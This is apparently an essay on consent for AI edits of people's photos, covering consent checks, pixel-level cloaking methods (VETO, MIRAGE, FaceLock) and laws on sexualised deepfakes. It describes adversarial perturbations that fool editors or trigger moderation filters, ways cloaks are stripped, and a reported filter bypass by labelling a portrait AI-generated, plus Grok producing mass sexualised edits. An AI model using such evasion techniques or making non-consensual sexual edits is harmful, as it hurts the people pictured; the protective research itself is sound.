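Requiring consent from everyone pictured would be a nuisance for family photos. Someone might want to turn a picture of twelve relatives into a watercolour for a grandmother's birthday. If each relative independently has a 90% chance of answering a request, the chance that all twelve answer is only about 28%. Asking only the people whose appearance the edit changes would not help, because the watercolour changes every face.

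Accessibility is a stronger objection. Typed instructions let people who can't see the screen well or control a mouse edit their own pictures. If the service requires a live selfie first, a blind user may struggle to frame her face, and someone with facial paralysis may fail a test that requires a smile. An off-by-default rule would then exclude some of the people who gain most from AI editors. Any service that adopts the rule needs another way to prove consent, such as a code sent to a known phone number, though this is weaker proof.

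Satire needs an exception for public figures. A service could limit this exception to drawings, since a cartoon is unlikely to pass for a photograph. The service would have to keep a list of office holders, because models often misjudge who is a public figure. Limiting the exception to drawings would still exclude photomontage, which satirists have used for a century.

News organisations need an exception for blurring witnesses' faces. A service could extend it to any edit that only hides a person, since such an edit rarely harms them.

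These objections are good reasons to reject one rule for all edits, but they are much weaker against a narrower default that a platform such as X could adopt easily. X already knows which account posted a photo, so it could show the edit button only to that account. Carla could still edit the party photo, so this would not amount to Ana's consent. Dev could still save a copy, but he would have to post it from his own account, where moderators could see who had done it. He could no longer change her picture underneath the original post just by typing a few words.

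The balance is different for an independent editing app, which has no information about where an upload came from. Most of its users are probably editing pictures of themselves and their families, so the app should ask for evidence of consent only when someone wants to make a serious change to another person.

### Refusing sexualised edits outright

For sexualised edits, a general-purpose service has the simpler option of refusing them all. A consent signal is useful only if it can change the service's decision. A service that always refuses has no reason to ask the person pictured for consent, look them up in a registry or store their face.

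The service still has to decide whether a picture contains a real person and whether the change is sexual, and it can get either wrong. xAI's line between real and imaginary adults makes the first decision harder than necessary, since people can disagree about whether a picture shows someone who exists, and Ren found that a note calling a portrait AI-generated could win approval. A service can avoid most of this difficulty by treating every person in an uploaded photograph as real. The second decision remains difficult, as Gemini's picture of the celebrity in a giant's hand suggests.

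Outright refusal blocks some edits that everyone involved wants. People who sell sexual pictures of themselves couldn't retouch them. A woman recovering from a mastectomy might want to see what reconstruction would look like, and a swimwear shop might want customers to try on its stock using their own photos. X's January rule on revealing clothing would also have blocked the picture Musk asked Grok's account to make of him in a bikini, although he was plainly happy with the result.

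Some of these losses are avoidable. A shop can show swimwear on a model hired and photographed for the purpose, and a surgeon's clinic can use medical software with the patient in the room. A service should also never treat a request to cover someone up as a sexualised edit, though Yang and colleagues' results suggest that filters do. For people who sell their own images, the remaining option is a specialist editor that requires live proof of consent from everyone shown, for each edit. A company that already runs such checks for its performers could offer one. A general editor with hundreds of millions of users would have to build the same checks for a small share of its customers, and each wrongly approved edit would produce a sexual picture of someone without their consent.

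## Protective changes to a photo's pixels

A registry entry or an account setting works only if the editing service checks it. Image cloaking puts the refusal in the photo itself. Before someone posts a photo, software makes small changes to its pixels that people barely notice but that cause an AI editor to fail on it or reject it. A screenshot keeps these changes but loses the metadata.

A digital photo stores three colour values for each pixel, usually between 0 and 255. Cloaking software searches for the changes to these values that disrupt the editor's output most, without moving any value by more than a fixed amount. Let *x* be the photo, *d* the changes, *E*(*x*, *q*) the picture the editor returns for that photo and an instruction *q*, and *D* a measure of how much two pictures differ. The software looks for the *d* that maximises

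*D*(*E*(*x* + *d*, *q*), *E*(*x*, *q*)), with every entry of *d* between −*b* and *b*.

If the bound *b* is 4, a colour value of 200 can end up anywhere from 196 to 204. The software calculates which way to move each value to increase the disruption, moves it a small step, and pulls back any value that has passed the bound. It repeats this a hundred to several thousand times.

Nobody can solve the problem exactly as written, because the person protecting the photo doesn't know what Dev will ask for and can't see inside a commercial editor. Cloaking methods therefore replace *D* with something computable. PhotoGuard, an early method from 2023, targets the part of an editor that converts the photo into numbers. It changes the photo so that those numbers move towards the ones for a plain grey image.

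### VETO: spreading the editor's attention

VETO, from researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt, can be applied without knowing the editing instruction. It interferes with how current editors copy from a photo. These editors start from random noise and refine it in steps into the new picture. At each step, a mechanism called attention uses numerical weights to set how much each small patch of the new picture draws from each patch of the source photo. When an editor redraws Ana's left eye, most of the weight should fall on her left eye in the source.

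VETO changes the pixels so that an edited patch draws more evenly on patches across the photo. It does this by maximising the entropy of the weights given to those source patches, −Σ *a* log *a*, where *a* is each weight in turn. Suppose a patch of the new eye can draw on only four source patches, which show eye, hair, wall and shoulder. With weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.17. With four equal weights, it reaches its maximum of about 1.39, and the new eye becomes a blend of all four.

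An older method, DeContext, instead reduces the total weight on the source photo, but the remaining weight can still fall on the most informative patches. When VETO's developers replaced their own goal with DeContext's, the share of edits that succeeded rose by 5 percentage points on one editor and 19 on another.

During the search, VETO gives the editor an empty instruction. The editor also needs a half-finished picture to work on, so VETO supplies the photo itself with noise added.

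*VETO* reports tests of two open-weight editors, FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit, on 300 synthetic photos, each paired with an editing instruction. A third of the instructions were harmless, a third would damage someone's reputation, and a third added graphic violence. The set has no category for sexual edits, so the results are only indirect evidence about those edits, which worry people most. On FLUX.2, human raters judged 89% of edits successful for unprotected photos and 4% for photos protected with a bound of 4. FIBO-Edit was harder to disrupt. With a bound of 12, its success rate fell from 72% to 15%.

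The stronger cloak also altered the photo more. LPIPS is a score for how different two pictures look, with 0 meaning identical. The FLUX.2 cloak scored 0.054 and the FIBO-Edit cloak 0.254. A single cloak optimised against both editors kept successful edits to 1.7% and 7.7%, as judged by an AI model, with an LPIPS score of 0.263. Cloaks made for FLUX.2 also worked on four of its variants, where 1.3% to 6% of edits succeeded. When the researchers gave FLUX.2 five attempts at each edit, the share that succeeded at least once rose from 3.3% to 7.3%.

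These figures are for photos left unprocessed after cloaking. Social networks usually compress and shrink photos, so the Darmstadt researchers also tested processed copies. To make a sturdier cloak, they had the software search for changes that also worked on randomly cropped, resized, rotated and compressed copies. The table gives successful edits on FLUX.2 as a percentage of those on unprotected photos processed the same way.

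| Processing before the edit | Basic cloak, bound 4 | Sturdier cloak, bound 8 | Sturdier cloak, bound 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| Cropping | 96% | 30% | 10% |
| Resizing | 93% | 9% | 2% |
| JPEG compression | 99% | 49% | 10% |
| JPEG compression, then resizing | 102% | 55% | 16% |
| Visible change (LPIPS) | 0.054 | 0.190 | 0.420 |

If Carla had used the basic cloak on the party photo, an ordinary upload could have removed nearly all its protection before Dev saw it. The strongest version keeps most of its effect after an upload, but it changes the picture about eight times as much, as measured by LPIPS. Even with the strongest version, software designed to remove cloaks brought the rate of successful edits back to about half the rate for unprotected photos.

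### MIRAGE: setting off the service's own filter

VETO needs a copy of the editor's weights, which OpenAI, Google and xAI don't release. In *MIRAGE*, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested PhotoGuard and three related cloaks, but not VETO, on the three companies' editors. None of the four stopped more than 14% of edits.

MIRAGE proposes a method of the same name that targets the moderation system that screens each uploaded photo, not the image generator. The method makes that system classify an ordinary photo as pornography, so the service refuses to edit it whatever the instruction.

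The companies keep their moderation models private as well, so Nasery and colleagues used eight public models as stand-ins. Most of these compute a feature vector for a whole picture, much as face-matching software does for a face. The researchers collected five sexual images and three text descriptions as targets. If *S*ᵢ(*x* + *d*) is the average similarity between the altered photo and the targets according to model *i*, MIRAGE looks for the *d* that maximises

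*S*₁(*x* + *d*) + *S*₂(*x* + *d*) + … + *S*₈(*x* + *d*),

again with a bound on every entry. One of the eight is itself a moderation model, which contributes its own score for how unsafe the photo looks. The reasoning is that changes which mislead eight different models will probably mislead a hidden ninth. The tests bear this out: with a bound of 8, Grok's refusals rose from 52% with four models to 75% with eight.

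With a bound of 16, GPT-Image-2 refused to edit any of the 148 protected photos, Grok Imagine refused 94%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image refused 88.5%. The next table shows how refusals depended on the bound in a subset of 48 photos of people, with the instruction to put the person in an office.

| Largest change to a colour value | GPT-Image-2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | Grok Imagine |
|---|---|---|---|
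| 2 | 7% | 0% | 5% |
| 4 | 50% | 17% | 23% |
| 8 | 90% | 75% | 77% |
| 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Nasery and colleagues call the changes imperceptible but acknowledge that larger bounds leave visible artefacts, and the best results come from the largest bound they tested. They give no LPIPS scores, so readers can't compare the damage directly with VETO's.

MIRAGE held up well to ordinary handling. All three editors refused every one of the 48 photos after heavy JPEG compression, after halving the photo's size, and after a simulated screenshot. With only 48 photos, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. A square crop like the ones social networks use for previews, combined with some sharpening, lowered refusals to between 73% and 77%. Someone able to run public image models could weaken the protection much more. In the hardest test using such models, the editors refused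 only 6% to 11% of the photos.

The method would be most useful for blocking edits that commercial services allow. In the Guardian's test, for example, a false alarm triggered by the photo could have stopped ChatGPT from removing the hijab.

If a social network screens uploads with similar models, the false alarm could also get Ana's ordinary portrait taken down as pornography or her account penalised. Nasery and colleagues didn't test this.

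### FaceLock and the choice of measure

MIRAGE's refusals are easy to count because the requester gets no picture. VETO's results depend on judging each edit, which counts as a failure if the editor ignored the instruction, lost the person's identity, or produced artefacts that made the picture unconvincing. A distorted sexual picture in which friends could still recognise Ana might therefore count as successful protection.

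FaceLock, introduced in *Edit Away and My Face Will not Stay* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), is designed to change a photo's pixels so that an AI editor carries out the instruction but returns somebody else's face. In one example, an editor asked to add sunglasses to an elderly man added them but also turned him into a young woman. To find suitable pixel changes, FaceLock passes the photo through the editor's encoder and decoder, compares the result with the original using face-recognition software, and searches for changes that make the two faces as different as possible.

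Wang and colleagues tested FaceLock on InstructPix2Pix, an older open-weight editor, using celebrity portraits and 25 instructions. They compared it with PhotoGuard and other defences on several measures. Four are shown below, and a lower score means better protection on each.

| What the score measures | No defence | PhotoGuard | FaceLock | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the change to the picture matches the instruction | 0.118 | 0.108 | 0.114 | PhotoGuard, narrowly |
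| Whether the edited picture matches a description of the intended result | 0.272 | 0.283 | 0.283 | No defence |
| Pixel similarity to the edit of an unprotected photo | n/a | 15.44 | 17.11 | PhotoGuard |
| Similarity of the face to the original | 0.833 | 0.590 | 0.315 | FaceLock, by a wide margin |

By the second measure, both defences are worse than leaving the photo alone. By the last, FaceLock is clearly the best.

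Wang and colleagues argue that the other measures can mislead, and they give a persuasive example. When they asked the editor to put a hat on someone, one defence failed and the editor added a green hat. The hat on the unprotected photo was a different colour, so the pixels differed a lot and the failed defence scored better than one that had worked. But the measure they chose is close to what FaceLock optimises, because both use face-recognition software, so a good score for FaceLock partly reflects that overlap.

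Other researchers have found similar reversals. *Proactive Defense Benchmark against Deepfake Generation* (2026) compared seven defences on StarGAN, an older tool for changing facial attributes. NullSwap came last for how much it changed the output's pixels but third for disrupting the person's identity. *Cross-Branch Conflict as a Shield* (2026), which proposes another cloak for faces, separately scores how well an edit follows the instruction. It splits the instruction into parts, such as the umbrella, the rain and the street in a request for a rainy street scene, and checks whether the edited picture contains each one.

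In *Revisiting "Edit Away and My Face Will Not Stay"*, Zerkowski, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) tested FaceLock with the code that Wang and colleagues had released and could not reproduce the reported trends. Their outputs were generally worse, and only a small fraction matched the quality of the published examples, although they also tried more photos and a harder set of faces. Anyone protecting a photo with FaceLock would presumably start from the same code, so these results are probably a better guide to what Ana could expect than the published ones.

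Zerkowski and colleagues also criticise researchers for judging defences mainly by whether the edit followed the instruction. They want researchers to weigh how well a defence hides the person's identity against how well it preserves the original photo. This is sensible, because a defence could score perfectly on identity by making the photo unrecognisable before anyone edits it.

No single measure suits every edit that Ana might object to. If Dev wants to put her in someone's arms, a changed face removes most of the harm, unless her dress or a tattoo identifies her. If he wants a sexual picture, a changed face is not enough. On Benn's argument, he would still be making pornography out of a photograph of Ana, although Benn thinks her claim weakens as the resemblance fades. Only a defence that prevents him from making any picture fully answers that objection.

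Compression weakens FaceLock too. In a separate robustness test, face similarity was 0.308 with no processing and 0.624 after moderate JPEG compression, about halfway back to the level for an unprotected photo.

### What cloaking cannot do

A cloak protects only the copies that someone altered before posting them. It doesn't protect Ben's original, other guests' pictures, or anything already online, and Dev needs only one unprotected photo. Ana also can't cloak the party photo herself, because Carla is posting it. Carla would need unusual equipment, because VETO took about 70 seconds per photo on a data-centre graphics processor, and MIRAGE took 15 minutes for a photo of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. A social network could add the cloak for her after its own resizing, but none of these studies tested this.

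A cloak also can't improve once the photo is out, so Dev can save the file and try again with next year's editor. Wang and colleagues warned that newer kinds of image generator might require changes to FaceLock. MIRAGE's success against Grok fluctuated between early and mid-June 2026, possibly because xAI had changed its filter without announcing it. Companies have a reason to close the gap that MIRAGE uses, because a filter that mistakes portraits for pornography annoys paying customers.

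Cloaks block wanted edits along with unwanted ones. In VETO's tests on FLUX.2, raters judged 94% of harmless edits successful on unprotected photos and only 9% on cloaked ones. Ana can avoid this by editing an uncloaked original, if she has one. If she can get only the cloaked copy Carla posted, she may be unable to use an AI editor to blur herself out of it.

Anyone can cloak a photo of anyone else. A politician's press office could cloak every official portrait, which would obstruct satire that a consent rule should allow. Carla could cloak the party photo because she dislikes AI, even though Ana would have been delighted to see herself as a watercolour.

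VETO gives the editing service a spoiled picture, and MIRAGE gives it a false report of sexual content. The service can't learn from either one that the depicted person objected, whether she objects to every edit or only to some, or how to ask her. Ben's note in the file's metadata at least identifies Ana and what she refuses.

Some researchers are working on cloaks that AI editors would recognise. *VETO* cites two such schemes, GuardDoor and VisiLock, in which the company that makes the editor trains it to respond to protected photos or to check for authorisation. This would make a cloak more like a real consent signal, but the cloak would lose the independence that made it attractive, because it would work only on editors whose makers had chosen to take part.

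## What the law requires, and tools that check nothing

Every consent signal except a cloak works only if the editing service chooses to look for it. Lawmakers could require services to look, but by December 2026 most had instead written rules for the person who requests the edit or the platform that later hosts the picture.

| Law or bill | Whom it binds | When it applies | Must an editor look for consent first? |
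|---|---|---|---|
| China's deep synthesis rules (2023) | The service | Before the edit | It must remind the user to get consent |
| EU ban on nudification tools (December 2026) | Makers of AI systems and professional users | Before the edit | Only if it is meant for intimate images |
| Minnesota's nudification law (2026) | Whoever runs the site or app | Before the edit | No, it must refuse |
| English creation offence (2026) | The requester | When the picture is made | No |
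| US Take It Down Act (2025) | Publishers and hosting platforms | After the edit | No |
| Denmark's likeness bill | Whoever shares an imitation | After the edit | No |
| US NO FAKES bill | Mainly platforms that knowingly host replicas | After the edit | No |
| EU data protection law | The service | Before and after | Not expressly, but it needs a legal basis for using the photo |

### The person who asks for the edit

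In England and Wales, Dev can commit a crime without showing the picture to anyone. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult, or to ask for one, without that adult's consent and without reasonably believing that they consent. The offence puts no duty on the editor, but if Dev typed that Ana had refused, the service's records would be strong evidence against him.

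The US federal Take It Down Act punishes people who knowingly publish intimate images without consent, so it doesn't cover a picture of an adult that Dev keeps to himself, but many state laws do. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reviews 63 laws from 44 states and finds that the vast majority target individuals who create, solicit or share such images.

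EU countries have until June 2027 to criminalise making a sexual fake of someone and then making it public, when this is likely to cause serious harm. The EU has also banned nudification tools, but the ban on using them applies to a "deployer", and the AI Act's definition of that word excludes people using a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A business that used such a tool on a photo of Ana would break the rule, but Dev, acting privately, probably would not. Some reports suggested the ban was broader, including Heinz and Batista Cabanas (2026), *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual ‘nudifier apps’*, which described it as covering users as well as developers.

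### The company that offers the editor

China has the broadest rule about consent to edits. Article 14 of its rules on deep synthesis, the official term for AI-made or AI-altered media, has applied since January 2023 to services that edit faces, voices and other biometric features. These services must prompt users to notify the person being edited and to get that person's separate consent, meaning consent given specifically for this processing rather than bundled with other terms.

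The rule covers slimming a colleague's face as well as sexual edits, although it may not cover a change that leaves the face alone, such as a new dress. The service only has to prompt the user about consent. A tick box like Venice's would probably be enough, and Ana would never hear about it. Services must verify a user's real identity before letting him publish, so the authorities can identify Dev, but no one has to check whether Ana agrees to the edit.

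China's Civil Code separately gives people rights over the making, use and publication of their likeness. The Lowy Institute's *Losing face?* describes how little control people may keep after they consent. Companies pay between $15 and $700 to license a face for AI-made dramas and advertisements, and an agreement for one advertisement may not make clear whether the company can reuse the face in a hundred others or sexualise it.

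The EU has gone further for intimate images. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to the AI Act that have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The other covers systems that generate or alter realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without consent that is "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit".

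A company breaks the second prohibition if it offers a system intended to make such images without consent. It also breaks the prohibition if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that can be obtained without significant technical modification. The company must also correct misuse that others report, so it can't ignore a newspaper's test of its photo-editing tool.

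Recital 12 explains how to read the prohibition but doesn't create duties of its own. Under it, a service intended for intimate images should have means "enabling the reliable collection and demonstration of consent of the depicted person". A tick box is hard to reconcile with this, because it shows only what Dev declared. A live recording of Ana naming the edit would come much closer.

For a general-purpose editor, the recital lists safeguards such as refusal training, filters and abuse detection. None of them involves contacting Ana, so the editor can comply by refusing every intimate edit of a real person.

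The prohibition is also narrower than its nickname suggests. It doesn't cover partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts, so it would still allow many of the bikini edits that helped bring it about, unless the swimwear was transparent or left the buttocks or breasts exposed. Nor does it cover cartoons, headscarf removals or non-sexual embraces. It also allows someone to change the background or brightness of an existing nude photo without the subject's consent, provided the change exposes no more of the body and doesn't alter any sexual activity shown.

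Some of these limits protect legitimate uses. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, supported the ban provided that it exempted such uses. The recital accordingly allows try-on and medical applications, but requires explicit consent if they expose intimate parts, with an exception for doctors treating a patient who cannot consent.

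Breaking the ban can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, people can complain to the authorities or go to court. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so companies don't yet have final guidance on how the ban applies.

American states rarely regulate the tools. Ding and colleagues found that only five of the 63 state laws explicitly target technology companies. Tennessee's law covers tools designed to make the material. Arkansas's lets the attorney general sue a tool's provider if someone used the tool to make the material and the provider lacked reasonable safeguards. A purpose-built undressing app that nobody had yet used might therefore break Tennessee's law but not Arkansas's. Virginia and Oregon relied on general consumer protection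 law when they sued over Grok.

Minnesota passed a stricter law in May 2026, after Ding and colleagues had collected their 63. It forbids anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" an image or doing it for them. As Ding and colleagues quote it, the prohibition makes no exception for consent. This makes it easier to enforce than the EU's rule, because nobody has to judge whether the consent was real, but it would also stop an adult from editing a picture of herself in this way.

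### Platforms that host the picture afterwards

Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid report. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. The report must come from the person shown, or someone acting for her, and include a statement that she didn't consent. Platforms therefore act on Ana's own word, which an editor almost never has, but they get it only after the picture exists and she has found it.

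Under British proposals described by Digital Watch, a single report of an intimate image would be enough to have it removed from every platform, and hash matching or a similar method would block new uploads. Internet providers would receive guidance on blocking sites that refuse to comply. The government is also legislating against the tools themselves, and The Next Web reported that it planned a ban by the end of 2026.

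The two likeness proposals cover more than sexual images. Denmark's would give people a right in their own face and voice that lasts until 50 years after death, with compensation and removal as remedies. It was still a proposal in July 2026, according to Passoja. The American NO FAKES bill would create a federal property right in a person's voice and visual likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it in June, but the full Senate and the House still had to vote.

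Under the bill, most violators would owe at least $5,000 per violation, and online platforms at least $750,000. Platforms would be liable only if they knew about the unauthorised replica, so an editor that never asked whether Ana had agreed might be safer than one that asked and ignored the answer. A platform would have a strong reason to act on complaints but less reason to search a consent registry beforehand.

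California offers a faster remedy than ordinary damages. Under a 2025 law, someone whose likeness is used without consent can ask a court for an emergency order, which the other side must obey within two business days. That may help an actor with a lawyer on call, but Ana would need to know who had the picture and be able to pay for the case.

### The party photo as personal data

Data protection law applies to mild edits as well as sexual ones, because a photo of an identifiable person is personal data whatever is done to it. On 23 February 2026, the European Data Protection Board announced that its chair, Anu Talus, had signed a statement representing 61 authorities around the world, coordinated by the Global Privacy Assembly, an international forum of privacy regulators. According to the EDPB's *AI-generated imagery and protection of privacy*, the statement expresses concern about realistic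 images of identifiable people made without their knowledge or consent, including defamatory ones.

The authorities called for robust safeguards, meaningful transparency, accessible ways for people to protect themselves, and attention to the risks to children. These principles would support a consent check but do not require one. The statement creates no new law, but in it the authorities tell companies that they believe existing privacy law applies to image generators.

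Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, Dev can usually rely on an exemption for purely personal activities, at least until he posts the result publicly. The service that processes the photo for him can't use that exemption, so it needs a legal basis for using Ana's data.

The service has few legal bases to choose from. A contract covers only the people who are party to it, so Dev's acceptance of the terms covers his data and not Ana's. Consent must come from Ana, and the service must be able to demonstrate it. That leaves "legitimate interests", which requires weighing the benefit of the processing against Ana's interests and rights. Correcting the light in a group photo easily passes that test, but putting her in bed with a stranger shouldn't, so the service would need her consent, which it hasn't asked for. This weighing resembles the earlier comparison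 between the harm of a wrong edit and that of a wrong refusal, except that a regulator can check the result.

Ana can also object to the processing. The service would have to recognise her to act on that objection when Dev uploads another photo. The GDPR generally prohibits face matching for identification without explicit consent or another narrow exception. She could consent to being recognised, but the service would still have to scan everyone else's face to find hers, as a registry would.

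Regulators used these general rules before the EU's ban existed. In October 2025, Italy's data protection authority temporarily barred an undressing service from processing Italian users' data, citing risks to the people involved, especially minors (MLex, 2025). When Grok's edits spread on X, investigations into the company began almost immediately, according to *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026).

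### Labels record AI, not consent

Several laws now require AI companies to mark their pictures. California's, which took effect in August 2026, covers providers with more than a million monthly users. They must embed the company's name, the AI system and its version, the time and an identifier in each image, or pay $5,000 a day for each violation. From January 2027, large platforms in California must also keep the provenance data in files they distribute. Carla's platform might then keep Ben's note along with the required label, instead of discarding it.

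But nobody has to record whether Ana agreed. Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026), in *AI/ML Deepfake Research is Misaligned with AI-Generated Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery*, argue that researchers also leave out consent. They distinguish harm to viewers, who may believe a fake, from harm to the person shown, who suffers even if every viewer knows the image is fake. Forums that share sexual fakes already label them as fake. Even a perfect detector of AI images would not separate acceptable pictures from abusive ones, because a synthetic nude may be a consenting adult's self-portrait and an authentic one may be a stolen photo.

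To measure the neglect, Qiwei and colleagues examined 39 highly cited papers from 2020 to 2025 on defences against deepfakes. Thirty-four never mentioned non-consensual intimate images, five mentioned them in passing, and none designed a defence for them. The method exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the search required a word such as "detection", "forensics" or "watermark", which favours papers about authenticity and could miss cloaking research. The argument doesn't depend on the count, however, since a label can be accurate without helping Ana.

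### Services built to undress people

Nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still online in the EU on the day its ban began to apply. The tenth, which was under Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported this finding from the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, which did the research for Green members of the European Parliament. The ten sites received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU.

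A first-day count is weak evidence of how well the ban will work in a year, but it does show the difficulty. An operator who sells undressed pictures of strangers has no reason to check a file or a registry for refusals, since nearly everyone in the photos would refuse. If the operator is also anonymous or outside the EU, a fine of €35 million may be impossible to collect.

Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, examined ten such sites and found that a search engine led straight to pages comparing them. It found no apps in Apple's or Google's stores aimed specifically at making nudes. A 2026 report by the Tech Transparency Project, which Ding and colleagues cite, seems to contradict this. The project found 47 apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's that could undress women or put them in minimal clothing.

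Offlimits looked for apps aimed specifically at nudity, while the Tech Transparency Project counted any app that could produce it. The project's figure of 705 million downloads must therefore include many by people who wanted the apps for something else.

Undressing services also depend on ordinary companies. Ding and colleagues used more than a hundred sources to identify 11 kinds of technology behind these images, from training data and models to search engines, advertising, app stores and payment systems. An audit they cite found that two large American companies provided hosting or content delivery to 62 of 85 undressing sites, and that a third company handled sign-in for 53.

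The map suggests that pressure might work on the companies these sites and apps rely on. In May 2025, the largest site for sexual deepfakes, with more than 650,000 users, closed permanently after a critical service provider withdrew. On the first day of the EU ban, the Commission used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps off their services. These companies can't find out whether Ana consented either, but they don't need to if the tool has no lawful use.

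### Models that anyone can run

Open-weight models are harder to police because anyone who downloads one can run it without the maker's checks. Ding and colleagues cite a count of almost 35,000 modified versions made to imitate particular people. Most were sexual and appeared intended for non-consensual images. Someone who runs one at home sends no request to a company, so no company has a chance to ask for Ana's consent.

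In 2025, after one hosting site banned AI models of real people, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to another. The research group AI Forensics audited the second site and found that only 3% of the hosted apps it examined moderated their own output, according to The Next Web.

The EU ban probably doesn't cover the original maker of a general model that produces intimate images only after significant technical modification, but it does cover someone who publishes a version built for that purpose. Under the regulation, open-source release affects which corrective measures count as reasonable. This allowance is hard to avoid because a maker can fix the next version but can't change copies people have already downloaded.

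Cloaking is the only signal that might still work on a private copy, but Dev can keep trying to get around it at home for as long as he likes.

### A test of what happens after a crackdown

Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied whether people stopped sharing sexual deepfakes after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act in spring 2025 and the largest site for them closed soon afterwards. They measured posting and the number of active contributors on three other sites that host the same material. They compared these with a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of unaffected series chosen to track the three sites before the events. If activity on the sites then fell below the mixture, the events probably had an effect.

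The researchers found no sustained decline. This is good evidence that the two events together didn't drive people off the remaining sites, but weaker evidence about the law's effect. The House vote came before the Act became law, and a year before platforms had to remove reported images within 48 hours. Because the closure followed quickly, the study also can't separate its effect from the vote's. If the vote had driven away a fifth of the contributors and people from the closed site had replaced them, the three sites would have looked unchanged. Total activity could still have fallen, because the closed site's posts had stopped.

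Evidence from other crackdowns is similar but less carefully measured. Qiwei and colleagues write that after Britain criminalised sharing these images, abuse moved to encrypted apps and platforms that ignore the law. They also write that tools remained available in South Korea after it criminalised possession. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, concludes that consent-based laws, detection tools and efforts to make victims more resilient each address only part of the problem, and wants governments to combine them with platform accountability.

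### Whether checks at ordinary editors still matter

Critics argue that if Dev can find an undressing site with one search, Grok's refusal delays him by only a minute, so a consent check would burden honest users and stop hardly anyone.

The surge of edits on X is the best evidence against this, because it suggests that many people who make these images aren't determined. Qiwei and colleagues report that Grok made about 311,000 images in the week before Musk posted a picture of an undressed woman on a rocket, and 4.4 million the week after, about 14 times as many. The count includes harmless pictures as well as sexualised ones. Undressing sites existed throughout, so their availability can't explain the jump.

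Grok's output was also large compared with that of the specialist sites. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made three million sexualised images. Over 11 days, the longer of the periods reported for that estimate, this is about 270,000 a day. The ten undressing sites had about 1.2 million visits a day in October 2026, so more than one visit in five would have had to produce a picture to match Grok. The comparison is rough, because some of Grok's images showed imaginary people and a visitor to an undressing site may make several pictures or none.

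An editor built into a social network can also cause harm that a specialist site can't, because it can publish the edited pictures beneath the woman's own post, where her followers will see them.

How much a refusal prevents depends on how many people then switch to another tool. If an ordinary editor refuses 1,000 people who would have used it to sexualise a photo, and 300 of them switch, the refusal has stopped 700 people from making a picture. If 950 switch, it has stopped 50. None of these studies measures the share who switch. The best test would follow people after a refusal, which is difficult to do ethically because some would go on to abuse someone while the researchers watched.

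The critics' argument is much weaker for edits that aren't sexual. Specialist sites sell nude edits, but there is little sign of similar sites for removing headscarves, changing a colleague's skin or inventing an embrace. People mostly make those edits with general-purpose tools, which often complied in the Guardian's test. Someone could still make them at home with an open-weight editor, but a relative who wants a wedding picture without the headscarf is unlikely to install one. Asking the person in the photo would change the most for these milder edits, because a large editing tool can't sensibly block them all and few requesters have another tool ready.
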